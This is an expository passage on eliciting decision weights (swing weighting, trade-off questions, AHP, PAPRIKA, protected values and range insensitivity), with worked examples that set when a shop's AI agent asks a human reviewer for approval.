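A common objection to swing weighting is that the imagined situation is unnatural. Nobody at the shop has lived through a day when every harm reached its worst level, and the owner may find it hard to care about 10 hours offline while also picturing 1,000 leaked records. The situation also puts a leak and an outage on the same day, and the additive model understates the harm of that combination.

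Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021) ran into this problem in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, when they reanalysed a 2013 decision by Swedish managers about how to respond to an invasive crayfish. The researchers instead started from a reasonably good outcome and asked their expert to compare small changes for the worse, one attribute at a time.

P-SWING (partial swing), from Danielson and Ekenberg (2019), *An improvement to swing techniques for elicitation in MCDM methods*, is a similar method that lets respondents compare steps between intermediate levels as well as full swings. Elenberg, Danielson and Komendantova (2020) explain in *A decision evaluation tool* that respondents compare only options that really exist, not invented extremes. An agent's future options don't exist yet when the owner gives the weights, so the shop would have to use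 past incidents and near misses.

Suppose the owner starts from a day without any harm and scores four setbacks of a familiar size. The analyst divides each score by the share of the range that the setback covers, then divides the results by their total:

| Setback | Share of range | Score | Score ÷ share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour offline | 0.10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 50 records exposed | 0.05 | 83 | 1,660 | 0.50 |
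| 10 hours of review | 0.10 | 17 | 170 | 0.05 |
| 400 dollars lost | 0.02 | 10 | 500 | 0.15 |

The outage now has the top score, although the weights have not changed. This is consistent because an hour offline is worse than 50 exposed records, while 1,000 exposed records are worse than 10 hours offline.

The drawback is that the weights now depend on the value functions. On the curved value function from the previous section, 50 records cover 0.125 of the range instead of 0.05, and the same answers give records a weight of only 0.28. Leaking 50 records still does about 3,000 reviewer-minutes of harm, because the owner judged a leak of that size directly. But the harm of a 1,000-record leak falls from 60,000 reviewer-minutes to about 23,000. So it makes sense to use familiar setbacks for the mistakes an agent makes often, and to ask separately about the worst leak.

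Pape also avoided extremes, by asking the 24 personnel professionals in that study to score the value of taking an average company into the top 10% at each activity. They took about 10 minutes to weight the main areas of work and 25 to weight the activities within them, and most said they enjoyed moving the cards around.

### Bounds instead of single scores

Owners may also doubt that the outage deserves exactly 60 points. Under Troffaes and Sahlin's definition, a score of 60 means that the owner is indifferent between undoing the outage for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of undoing the leak and a 40% chance of undoing nothing. This definition suits the approval rule, which multiplies harms by probabilities. However, Riabacke and colleagues note that people tend to overvalue certainty. This would push the lower scores up.

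The owner may be unable to name the exact chance. For example, they may clearly prefer undoing the outage to a 50% chance of undoing the leak, and clearly prefer a 70% chance of undoing the leak to undoing the outage, but be unsure in between. The outage score then lies between 50 and 70. The analyst keeps every set of weights that fits all the owner's answers. This takes two judgments per swing instead of one.

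Suppose the owner also puts money between 20 and 40 and reviewer time between 5 and 20, with records still at 100. One record is then worth 30 to 120 reviewer-minutes, an hour offline 1,500 to 8,400, and a dollar 0.3 to 2.4. If a review takes 3 minutes and catches every error, the agent should ask whenever the expected harm of acting is above 3 reviewer-minutes:

| Action | Chance of error | Harm if it goes wrong | Expected harm (reviewer-minutes) | Result |
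|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a customer file | 0.5% | 50 records | 7.5 to 30 | Ask |
| Pay a small refund | 2% | 40 dollars | 0.2 to 1.9 | Do not ask |
| Pay a large refund | 2% | 400 dollars | 2.4 to 19.2 | Undecided |
| Update prices | 0.1% | 400 dollars and 1 hour offline | 1.6 to 9.4 | Undecided |

The owner's doubts don't change whether the agent should ask for approval to act on the customer file or make the small refund, so those two actions don't need more exact scores. For the other two actions, it is most useful to ask the owner about reviewer time, because every harm in the table depends on it. If the owner reconsiders and lowers the upper limit for reviewer time from 20 to 10, the expected harm is at least 4.8 reviewer-minutes for the large refund and 3.2 for the price update, and the agent should ask for approval in both cases.

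If the owner can't narrow the scores, Sahlin and colleagues suggest, among other things, choosing the option with the best worst case. For approval requests, the option this rule picks can depend on the unit. In reviewer-minutes, asking about the price update always takes 3, while not asking could do harm equal to 9.4, so the agent should ask. In dollars, the 3 minutes could cost as much as $10, while not asking would cost at most $7.40, so the agent should not ask. The shop would do better to openly choose a default for undecided actions, such as always asking until it has more data on the agent's errors.

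The crayfish studies show roughly how far bounds can narrow a choice. With made-up but plausible numbers, Troffaes and Sahlin ruled out four of six options for dealing with the crayfish. The later study used judgments from Edsman, who had more than 30 years of experience with crayfish. Edsman in effect gave the worst of the small changes 100 points and the others 35 to 60, 40 to 50, and 4 to 10. These bounds, together with wide uncertainty about whether any crayfish were left, ruled out only two of the six options at first and a third after further analysis. The questions about gambles were hard for someone new to them, even with a computer interface and practice examples, and Sahlin and colleagues recommend using a facilitator.

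### Anchoring in SMART and Swing

Anchoring affects weights as well as value functions, because the respondent starts from a fixed number, 10 in SMART and 100 in swing weighting. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2022) cites an earlier participant who scored the same three attributes 100, 90 and 70 with swing weighting and 40, 20 and 10 with SMART. The top attribute has 1.4 times the weight of the bottom one with swing weighting and 4 times with SMART.

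Starting from 100 and starting from 10 both probably make the weights too equal. Suppose the shop's owner thinks the swings deserve 100, 60, 30 and 10, but moves only half as far from the starting number as they should. Starting from 100, they give 100, 80, 65 and 55. One record is then worth 11 reviewer-minutes, the threshold for the file of 50 records rises from 0.1% to 0.55%, and an agent that misdirects 0.5% of files would send the file without asking. Starting from 10, they give 55, 35, 20 and 10, a record is worth 33 reviewer-minutes, and the threshold is 0.18%. Swing weighting, which starts from 100, does worse here because it distorts the smallest score most, and in the shop that score is for reviewer time, which every threshold depends on.

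Rezaei and colleagues tested this on 146 students in Tehran, nearly all of them in management or industrial engineering, who weighted cost, time, environmental effects and comfort for a trip across the city. Each student used SMART, Swing and the best-worst method, in random order. In the best-worst method, the respondent picks the most and least important attributes, then rates from 1 to 9 how strongly they prefer the most important one to each of the others, and each of the others to the least important one. A computer then finds the weights that best fit both sets of answers. Since one set starts from the most important attribute and the other from the least important, the effects of the two anchors might cancel out.

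These are the average weights for the 84 students who named the same most and least important attributes with all three methods:

| Attribute | Best-worst | SMART | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.555 | 0.425 | 0.367 |
| Second | 0.240 | 0.304 | 0.292 |
| Third | 0.144 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Least important | 0.061 | 0.065 | 0.119 |

SMART and Swing differed in the direction anchoring predicts. The top weight was about 3 times the bottom one with Swing, 6.5 times with SMART and 9 times with the best-worst method. If the shop's weights had these spreads, one record would be worth about 19, 39 or 55 reviewer-minutes, depending only on the method.

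Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the best-worst weights are less biased. This is plausible, but the experiment can't show it, because nobody knows the students' true weights and a method can also spread weights too far. Rezaei also invented the best-worst method. Its scale stops at 9, which is a limitation for approval requests, because an owner can't say that the worst leak is 50 times as bad as using up the whole range of reviewer time.

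The shop can use two anchors without the scale. The owner scores the swings down from 100, and on another day scores them up from 10 for reviewer time, with no upper limit. If one leaked record works out to 11 reviewer-minutes the first time and 33 the second, the shop should ask the owner to compare leaked records with reviewer time directly, using the trade-off questions in the next section. It should not simply average the two answers, because both are probably too low.

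## Pairwise trade-off judgments

An owner who gives an outage 60 points and a leak 100 may have no clear idea what 60 points means. In a trade-off question, the analyst instead describes two situations and changes one number, such as the number of exposed records, until the owner finds the situations equally bad. That number is the owner's indifference point, and the analyst calculates the weights from it. Keeney and Raiffa describe the procedure in their 1976 book.

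### From an indifference point to a weight

The procedure starts like swing weighting, with fixed ranges and a ranking of the swings. In the shop, records rank first. The analyst then describes two bad days, and on both the shop loses 20,000 dollars and uses 100 hours of review.

- On day A, the servers stay up and 1,000 records leak.
- On day B, the shop is offline for 10 hours and fewer records leak.

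If no records leaked on day B, the owner would choose day B, because they consider the full leak worse than the full outage. If 1,000 leaked, the owner would choose day A. The analyst tries numbers in between until the owner has no preference, which happens at 300. The owner therefore values keeping 700 records from leaking as much as avoiding the whole outage.

In the additive model, equally bad days have equal total harm:

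w(records) + w(money) + w(time) = w(records) × v(300) + w(outage) + w(money) + w(time).

Money and reviewer time are the same on both sides and cancel, which leaves

w(outage) = w(records) × (1 − v(300)).

Textbooks usually score the worst level of an attribute 0 and the best level 1, the reverse of the harm scores used here. With B for the top-ranked attribute, k for any other, and x for the level of B at the indifference point, the formula is then

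w_k = w_B × v_B(x).

If the value function is a straight line, 300 records score 0.3 for harm, and the outage gets 0.7 of the weight of records. Swing scoring gave it 0.6. The analyst repeats the question with money and then reviewer time in place of the outage. These questions and the rule that the weights add up to 1 determine all four weights:

| Harm avoided completely | Records spared for the same benefit | Ratio to records (trade-off) | Ratio to records (swing) | Weight (trade-off) |
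|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed records | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Outage, 10 hours | 700 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Money loss, 20,000 dollars | 300 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| Reviewer time, 100 hours | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

An hour offline is now as bad as 4,200 reviewer-minutes, up from 3,600, and a record is still equivalent to 60 reviewer-minutes. The last row compares records with reviewer time directly, for use when two rounds of swing scores differ on that trade-off.

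A person's answer to a trade-off question has to be converted using their value function before it gives a weight. In an example from Morton, a buyer prefers a small flat at £120,000 to a larger one at £220,000. The analyst raises the small flat's price until, at £180,000, the buyer has no preference. The small flat is now £40,000 cheaper, which is 40% of the price range. The buyer's value function gives that saving 50 points out of 100, because money matters more to them when the price is high. Size therefore gets 0.5 times the weight of cost, where a linear value function would have given 0.4.

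### When the two answers disagree

The analyst now has 0.6 from swing scoring and 0.7 from the trade-off. Averaging them would hide the disagreement, so it is better to ask the owner about a choice on which they conflict. With 1,000 records leaking and the shop offline for 10 hours, would the owner rather spare 650 records or get the servers back? The outage is as bad as leaking 600 records according to the swing score and 700 according to the trade-off, so sparing the records is better by the first and getting the servers back is better by the second. The owner has to give up one of the answers, and their reason may be more useful than the number. For example, they may have pictured headlines about the leak in the first round and lost orders in the second.

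The two answers may also disagree because the calculation assumed that harm rises in a straight line with the number of records. On the curve that the owner drew by midvalue splitting, 300 records score 0.5, so sparing the other 700 removes only half the harm, and the same trade-off answer gives the outage 0.5 of the weight of records. This result fits the known biases better than 0.7 does. Scoring down from 100 tends to leave the lower scores too high, so the outage's weight should probably be below 0.6. Trade-off answers tend to err in the other direction, for reasons given below, so its weight should probably be above 0.5. With the straight line, the same corrections would push 0.6 down and 0.7 up, moving the two answers further apart.

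The curve also suggests that one of the questions was badly chosen. Sparing 100 of 1,000 records removes only 0.0625 of the harm on the curve, so reviewer time would get a much smaller weight, and leaking the file of 50 records would be as bad as 12,000 reviewer-minutes instead of 3,000. The analyst can check this by asking how many leaked records, on a day that would otherwise have no leak, would be as bad as 100 hours of review. The curve predicts 25. If the owner says 100 again, the curve or the earlier answer is wrong. The shop should rely more on this second question because the agent's mistakes are mostly small leaks.

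Disagreement over a trade-off ratio sometimes doesn't change whether the agent asks for approval. With linear value functions, a botched price update that loses 400 dollars and causes an hour of downtime is as bad as 3,960 reviewer-minutes at a ratio of 0.6 and 4,560 at 0.7. For a 3-minute review, the agent should therefore ask when its error rate exceeds about 0.076% at the first ratio or 0.066% at the second. The choice between the two ratios matters only if the error rate falls between those thresholds.

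### Which attribute serves as the reference

The team that tested anchoring in value functions also looked for it in trade-offs. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people in six European countries to imagine choosing a flat by its rent (600 to 1,500 euros), commute (5 to 15 kilometres) and distance to the shops (100 to 500 metres). Each person ranked the three attributes and answered three trade-off questions. One participant, who ranked rent first and the shops last, gave these answers:

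- Cutting the commute from 15 to 5 kilometres is as good as cutting the rent from 1,500 to 1,000 euros.
- Cutting the distance to the shops from 500 to 100 metres is as good as cutting the rent from 1,500 to 1,200 euros.
- Cutting the distance to the shops from 500 to 100 metres is as good as cutting the commute from 15 to 10 kilometres.

The first two answers compare the other attributes with the most important one and give the commute a weight of 0.250. The last two compare the other attributes with the least important one and give the commute a weight of 0.286. The same person gave both sets of answers in one session.

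The averages for all participants show the same pattern. The combined method in the last column uses all three answers.

| Attribute | Best as reference | Worst as reference | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.553 | 0.581 |
| Middle | 0.272 | 0.331 | 0.299 |
| Least important | 0.135 | 0.116 | 0.116 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to respondents stopping too early. In each question, the respondent starts from the worst level of one attribute and improves it until it matches the full swing of another. Stopping too early makes the attribute being improved look more valuable than it is.

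Suppose the shop's outage really deserves 0.6 of the weight of records, and reviewer time 0.1. With records as the reference, the owner should spare 600 records to match the outage. If they stop 10% early, at 540, the outage gets 0.54. With reviewer time as the reference, the owner should shorten the outage by 1 hour 40 minutes to match saving 100 hours of review. If they stop 10% early, at 1 hour 30 minutes, the outage gets 0.67. Stopping early therefore overvalues records in the first question and the outage in the second.

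Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei proposed the best-worst trade-off method in 2022. It works like the best-worst method in the previous section, but uses trade-off quantities instead of ratings from 1 to 9, so the ratios have no upper limit. A computer picks the weights that minimize the largest misfit with the answers.

The experiment clearly shows that the choice of reference changes the weights. When Sun and colleagues simulated choices among five flats, the two single-reference procedures ranked about 15% of the pairs in opposite order. The evidence that the combined weights are more accurate is weaker. They fall between the other two sets largely because the computer fits both sets of answers. With three attributes, the combined weight of the least important attribute must also mathematically equal its weight in the worst-as-reference column. Stopping early is only one possible explanation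 for the conflict among the three answers. People who simply prefer answers near the middle of a scale would overstate the least important attribute when comparing it with the most important one, which would produce the same conflict.

Both procedures share one question, which compares the best attribute with the worst, and Sun and colleagues treat its answer as fixed. This is a practical problem for approval requests because, in the shop, that question compares records with reviewer time and sets the threshold for customer files. If the owner stops at 90 records instead of 100, one record becomes worth 67 reviewer-minutes instead of 60, and neither procedure includes a question in the opposite direction that would correct this. The analyst could ask the question twice, once working up from sparing no records and once working down from sparing far too many.

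The experiment also includes a quick test of the additive model. After finding an indifference point between two attributes, the researchers changed the third from its worst to its best level in both options and asked whether the person was still indifferent. In the shop example, the owner finds sparing 300 records as good as avoiding the 20,000-dollar loss on a day when the shop is also offline. The analyst then removes the outage from both options. If leaks are worse while staff cannot warn customers, the owner will now want to spare more than 300 records to make up for the money, and the additive model is wrong.

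### Ratios of importance

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty published in 1980, also works with pairs. For every pair of criteria, the respondent rates how much more important one is than the other, usually on a scale from 1 ("equally important") to 9 ("extremely more important"). Suppose the shop's owner rates records 2 against outages, 3 against money and 9 against reviewer time; outages 2 against money and 5 against reviewer time; and money 3 against reviewer time. These ratings aren't quite consistent, since the records–outages and outages–reviewer time ratings imply that records should get 2 × 5 = 10 against reviewer time, not 9. One common way to get weights is to multiply the four ratings in each criterion's row (including a 1 for the criterion against itself), take the fourth root, and divide by the total of the four roots. This gives 0.51 for records, 0.28 for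 outages, 0.16 for money and 0.05 for reviewer time, close to the swing weights.

The extra questions are useful because they expose contradictions. But the question "how much more important are records than reviewer time?" doesn't specify a range for either, and Baron (1997) concludes in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* that people often ignore how much is at stake when they judge importance. The shop can turn the question into a swing comparison by asking how much worse a leak of 1,000 records is than 100 hours of review.

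AHP can also score the options themselves through pairwise comparisons, but Morton notes the criticism that this can cause rank reversals, where adding an option changes the order of the existing ones. Suppose an agent can restore a broken price list in two ways. Method 1 is four times as good as method 2 on outage, method 2 is three times as good on money, and the two criteria have equal weights. AHP makes the scores on each criterion add up to 1, so method 1 gets (0.8 + 0.25)/2 = 0.525 and method 2 gets 0.475. Then the agent finds that it can also run method 1 from a second server, with identical results. Each version of method 1 now scores 0.32 and method 2 scores 0.36, so method 2 ranks first. An agent's options change all the time, so a shop that prefers AHP should use it only for weights and score the harms on fixed value functions.

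### Ranking pairs of options

People find it easier to say which of two things is worse than to say how much worse. In PAPRIKA (short for "potentially all pairwise rankings of all possible alternatives"), respondents make only the first kind of judgment. Each harm has a few levels, and the respondent compares pairs of hypothetical options that usually differ on only two harms. For example, they might judge whether exposing 50 records is worse than being offline for an hour. The software skips every pair that earlier answers settle. If an hour offline is worse than exposing 50 records, and exposing 50 records is worse than losing 400 dollars, it skips the comparison between the hour offline and the 400 dollars. It then finds points for each level that reproduce all the rankings.

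With three levels for each of its four harms, the shop has 81 possible combinations and 2,025 pairs in which neither combination is at least as good as the other on every harm. Stakeholders rank only a small fraction of these pairs. A model with five harms at three levels requires about 25 rankings, and one with eight harms at four levels requires about 95.

Rankings only put limits on the ratio between two harms, which is a weakness when the ratio is used to decide whether an agent asks for approval. Suppose the owner ranks a leak of 50 records as worse than 10 hours of review but better than 100 hours. Leaking one record is then equivalent to between 12 and 120 minutes of review. The review times offered for comparison should therefore be close together around the values that would change a decision.

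In a choice experiment, many people each choose between a few pairs or small sets of options, and an analyst fits one set of weights to all the choices. The usual statistical model makes the probability of choosing option A over option B

1 / (1 + e^(H_A − H_B)),

where H_A and H_B are the total harms of the two options. If half of the shop's customers would rather have a leak of 50 records and half would rather have the shop spend 50 hours on reviews, the model treats the two as equally bad. Health researchers have used similar paired comparisons of illnesses. This suits a shop with thousands of customers who will each answer only a few questions, but the result describes the whole group and may fit no single customer.

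| Method | Questions for N harms | Shop (4 harms) |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off, one reference | N − 1 | 3 |
| Best-worst trade-off | 2N − 3 | 5 |
| AHP | N(N − 1)/2 | 6 |
| Trade-off, every pair in both directions | N(N − 1) | 12 |
| PAPRIKA | Depends on the number of levels | Probably fewer than 25 |

The counts leave out the questions about value functions. With records as the only reference, the shop needs a value function only for records, while the best-worst trade-off needs one for every harm except the least important. Riabacke and colleagues consider trade-off questions harder to answer than swing scores and report that trade-off questions tend to give the most important attribute more weight. For most shops, it seems sensible to use swing scores for all the harms and trade-off questions only for the ratios that determine whether the agent asks for approval.

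### People who refuse to trade

A customer may answer that no amount of saved time justifies exposing a home address. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, call this a protected value, one that a person refuses to trade for anything, especially money. They propose that such values come from absolute rules about actions, which apply whatever the consequences. In their five studies, people who refused to trade also tended to treat a small violation as being as bad as a large one, to get angry at the question, and to deny that the trade-off was necessary.

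People can also get angry at the person who considers the trade. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, told 228 people about a hospital director who could spend a million dollars on saving a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. On a 1 to 7 scale, outrage at the director averaged 1.5 when he quickly chose the boy and 3.4 when he chose the boy after long thought. Other participants read about a director deciding which of two sick boys would get a single donated liver. In that case, outrage was lower after long thought (3.2) than after a quick decision (4.4).

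Tetlock and colleagues call the first kind of choice a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one. The choice between the two boys is a tragic trade-off, with sacred values on both sides. An analyst who asks customers how many reviewer-minutes their home address is worth is proposing a taboo trade-off. If the shop has only one reviewer, nobody checks the files that could leak while that person reviews low-risk messages, so the analyst can truthfully present the choice as privacy against privacy, which may get more answers. In an experiment in Baron and Leshner's *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), participants had to cut one of two government programmes that they considered protected, and in 66% of cases they did not think it immoral to cut either.

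Baron and Leshner also tested how firm protected values are. Asking people to think of counterexamples changed only about 10% of the protected answers. Low probabilities had a larger effect. In another experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might, for example, kill some people or make a species extinct. These are the shares of cases in which they approved it when the benefit was certain:

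| Chance of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |

People who had said that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm still approved it in 43% of cases when the harm was very unlikely. Baron and Leshner therefore suggest measuring trade-offs at small amounts and low probabilities, then extrapolating. Suppose the shop's owner would skip a 3-minute review if the chance of exposing a home address were 1 in 100,000, but not if it were 1 in 1,000. Preventing one exposure is then worth between 3,000 and 300,000 reviewer-minutes, a wide but finite range. However, most of the protected answers in the experiment did not change even at 1 in 10 million. Baron and Leshner also note that people may treat tiny probabilities as zero, in which case their approval reveals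 little about the trade-off, and that they may not accept the extrapolation.

### "Always ask" as a reply

One reply is to leave protected harms out of the weighting and turn them into rules. If the agent must always ask before it touches home addresses, nobody has to assign that harm a weight. This fits the idea that protected values concern actions, and it keeps one person's infinite weight from swamping a group average. Such a rule takes little review time when the action is rare. If the agent exports home addresses five times a week, review takes 15 minutes a week.

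Asking for approval doesn't fit well with an infinite harm weight. A reviewer who misses some errors leaves a small chance of harm, and a small chance of an infinitely bad harm is still infinitely bad. Someone who gave privacy infinite weight would therefore have to forbid the export altogether. A customer who is satisfied with a human check has accepted some risk, so their weight is finite.

The rule takes up a lot of reviewer time for little benefit when the action is common and the harm very unlikely. Suppose the agent sends 200 routine messages a day, each with a 1-in-a-million chance of exposing a customer's address. Reviewing them all takes 10 hours a day, or 50,000 hours over almost 14 years to prevent one exposure. The extra requests may also cause approval fatigue. If the agent also proposes sending 20 customer files a day, 0.5% of them to the wrong address, and the tired reviewer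 misses one in ten of those errors, then 50 files containing 2,500 records are misdirected over the same period. *The price of not putting a price on love* (2016) found a similar effect in shoppers. People who avoided weighing money against a loved one spent more than they would have by looking for cheaper options.

A rule that requires an agent to ask for approval also ignores the harm from waiting. If a web page is exposing customers' addresses at 3 a.m., an agent that must ask before touching customer data leaves the page up until the reviewer wakes. Stakeholders with protected values may underweight this harm. In *Protected values and omission bias*, Ritov and Baron (1999) found that people with protected values were less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several.

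The shop could limit the rule to actions above some chance of harm, such as 1 in 100,000. With a 3-minute review, this still trades exposures against reviewer time, at 300,000 minutes per exposure, but people who would never name that number may accept the limit. For the routine messages, it would be better to remove the agent's access to home addresses, which protects the addresses without using any of the reviewer's time.

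## Range insensitivity

As explained in the section on swing weighting, a weight applies only to the range it was given for. If the agent could export at most 100 customer records at a time instead of 1,000, the owner's swing score for records should drop from 100 to 10, and the scores for outage, money and reviewer time should stay at 60, 30 and 10. One record would still be as bad as 60 reviewer-minutes.

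Many people would leave the score at or near 100. At 100, one misdirected record counts as 600 reviewer-minutes of harm, and the approval threshold for the file of 50 records falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. An agent that misdirects one file in 2,000 would have to ask for approval every time. For every 1,000 files, the reviewer would spend 3,000 minutes to prevent 1,500 minutes of harm.

The same mistake can make an agent ask for approval too rarely. If the range had to cover a database of 10,000 customers, the score should rise to 1,000. If it stays at 100, each record is weighted the same as only 6 reviewer-minutes and the threshold for asking is 1%, so an agent that misdirects 0.5% of files no longer asks.

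Decision analysts call this range insensitivity. In *Measuring value tradeoffs*, Baron (2000) quotes Ralph Keeney calling it "the most common critical mistake" in assigning weights.

### How far a weight should move

With a straight-line value function, each record adds w/R to total harm, where w is the weight of records and R is their range. The harm of one record doesn't depend on how many others could have leaked, so this ratio has to stay the same when the range changes from R to r:

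w(new) = w(old) × r/R.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derive a more general rule for curved value functions, in which the weight changes in proportion to the harm that the new range covers. On the curve that the owner drew by midvalue splitting, a leak of 100 records scores 0.25, so the swing score should fall from 100 to 25 rather than to 10.

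Both rules apply before the analyst divides the scores by their total. In the straight-line case the new total is 110, so the final weight of records falls from 0.50 to 0.09, not to 0.05. To allow for this, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, compared each weight with the combined weight of everything else. Their range sensitivity index, as Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, writes it out, is

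RSI = [λ/(1 − λ) − γ/(1 − γ)] / [λ\*/(1 − λ\*) − γ/(1 − γ)],

where γ is the weight a person gave at the old range, λ the weight they give at the new one, and λ\* the weight they should give. The index is 1 if they adjust fully and 0 if they don't adjust at all.

In the shop, γ/(1 − γ) is 0.50/0.50 = 1, and λ\*/(1 − λ\*) is 10/100 = 0.1. If the owner lowers the score for records from 100 to 55, λ/(1 − λ) is 0.55 and the index is (0.55 − 1)/(0.1 − 1) = 0.5. The owner has made half the adjustment, but one record still counts as much as 330 reviewer-minutes, which is 5.5 times the correct number.

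### What people do when a range changes

In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, 20 psychology students used SMART to weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for a natural gas plant, then did it again with one range changed. For example, the worst apartment had 20 break-ins a year in one version and 15 in the other. Although the instructions told the students to take ranges into account, only 19 of the 40 revised weights moved in the right direction, while 16 moved in the wrong direction and 5 did not change. Only one of the 40 was correct. On its own this is weak evidence, because the ranges changed by no more than a third and ordinary inconsistency could have hidden such small adjustments.

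The second experiment made the problem much easier. The experimenters told 69 other students that gas mileage was twice as important as a car's weight when the cars got 10 to 30 miles per gallon. They then doubled every car's mileage, to a range of 20 to 60, which should have raised the ratio from 2:1 to 4:1. Of the 34 students who had to say whether the weights should change, 24 said no and 5 gave the right answer. The other 35 were told to change the weights, and only 7 moved them in the right direction.

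Mileage was an unlucky choice, though. Over 100 miles, going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons of fuel, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. A student thinking about fuel bills would have lowered the weight on mileage. The experimenters' scores for the cars ruled out this reading, but that would have been easy to miss.

Von Nitzsch and Weber tested two methods, asking people directly for the ratio between weights and estimating the weights by regression. People adjusted their weights too little for the range with both methods, though the regression was less biased. Monat reported that the index ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 with a mean of 0.34, and a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler found the same mean.

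The size of the error depends on how people are asked for their weights. Fischer (1995) compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. In one task, which Baron describes, people judged jobs that differed in starting salary (25,000 to 35,000 dollars) and vacation (either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25). When people weighted the two ranges directly, they gave vacation no more weight relative to salary when its range doubled. Vacation's relative weight came closer to doubling when they gave swing weights, or when they lowered the top salary until the gain in salary was worth as much to them as the gain in vacation.

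The table applies the index values that Monat reports to the shop after the range of records has fallen from 1,000 to 100. The table is only a rough guide, because the experiments changed their ranges by much less than a factor of ten.

| Method | Index | Score for records | Reviewer-minutes per record | Threshold for 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adjustment | 1 | 10 | 60 | 0.1% |
| Trade-off, highest | 0.78 | 30 | 179 | 0.034% |
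| Trade-off, lowest | 0.63 | 43 | 260 | 0.023% |
| Swing | 0.62 | 44 | 265 | 0.023% |
| Direct importance | 0.12 | 89 | 535 | 0.011% |
| No adjustment | 0 | 100 | 600 | 0.01% |

Swing and trade-off questions do much better than direct importance questions, but even at the highest index, each record still gets about three times the harm it should. Fischer attributes the improvement to people paying more attention to ranges when a question makes them compare a change in one attribute with a change in another.

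Fischer also found that trade-off questions gave the most important attribute more weight than swing scores or direct importance did. In the shop, trade-off questions would therefore tend to give harm to records more weight relative to reviewer time, and the agent would ask for approval more often. This could happen because people stop adjusting too early, as described in the previous section, since the most important attribute is usually the one they adjust.

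Another of Baron's experiments shows the error in dollars per hour. Baron asked 53 people to compare differences in the price of a CD player with differences in travel time, and to say how much the smaller difference mattered as a percentage of the larger. Their answers implied that an hour was worth about 16 dollars when they compared 10 dollars with an hour, and 24 dollars when they compared 20 dollars with half an hour. If they had ignored the amounts completely, the value of an hour would have quadrupled, so they adjusted for most of the change but not all. For a television set at three times the price, the two values were 26 and 56 dollars.

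There are few newer tests of range insensitivity. Sun (2026), in *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, studied anchoring, framing, loss aversion and the preference for the status quo, but not ranges. Most participants in the older studies were students or university staff, and Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, points out that students in a laboratory have no stake in the result. A shop owner who pays the reviewer might adjust weights to the ranges more carefully.

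### When an unchanged answer is correct

Monat counts a 1991 study by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron as evidence of range insensitivity because weights didn't respond to the range in five of its six experiments. Baron reads the result differently. Participants rated whole options that varied on two attributes, such as the price of a purchase and the travel time to the store. From these ratings, Beattie and Baron calculated how much of one attribute made up for a change in the other, and this rate should be the same whatever the range.

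The shop's owner could rate whole incidents in the same way. If the ratings imply that one leaked record is as bad as 60 reviewer-minutes when the list includes leaks of up to 1,000 records, they should imply the same rate when the largest leak is 100. A constant rate per record means that the weight of the whole range has shrunk in proportion to the range. Beattie and Baron's five experiments are therefore evidence that people can adjust weights well when the range changes.

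The exception involved arbitrary scales for leadership and interpersonal skills. A range effect is reasonable there, because a score of 40 means little to someone who doesn't know what other people scored. The shop's constructed scale for customer dignity avoids this problem only if people understand each level without looking at the others.

Baron later became more pessimistic about ratings of whole options. Other researchers had found range effects for attributes as concrete as an apartment's distance from campus, and Baron's own experiments produced mixed results. In one, each screen showed four purchases. The first two set the range of prices and travel times, and the other two tested its effect. When people rated the purchases one by one, a narrow range of prices shifted their ratings towards the cheaper purchase and a wide range shifted them towards the quicker one. When they compared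 two purchases at a time, the range made no significant difference. This result favours methods such as PAPRIKA, where people only compare pairs.

### Why weights stay the same

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people treat importance as a fairly stable property of an attribute and judge it using their own idea of a plausible range. An owner who scores privacy may be thinking of leaks in the news that exposed millions of records, even if the form specifies 100. Changing the number on the form would then have little effect on the score.

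Everyday statements about importance depend on the range the speaker has in mind. Pöyhönen gives the example of a job seeker who says that salary matters most but wouldn't take a worse job for an extra 10 Finnish marks. The statement is true for the salaries the job seeker had in mind. Pajala, Korhonen and Wallenius (2019), in *Judgments of importance revisited*, nevertheless call it surprisingly common to assume that a more important criterion has a larger weight.

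Pöyhönen proposes another cause, that the numbers people give mostly reflect a ranking. If the shop cut the range of records from 1,000 to 700, records would still rank first, ahead of the outage. An owner who scores by rank would give 100, 60, 30 and 10 again. The ranking would be correct both times, but one record would go from 60 to 86 reviewer-minutes.

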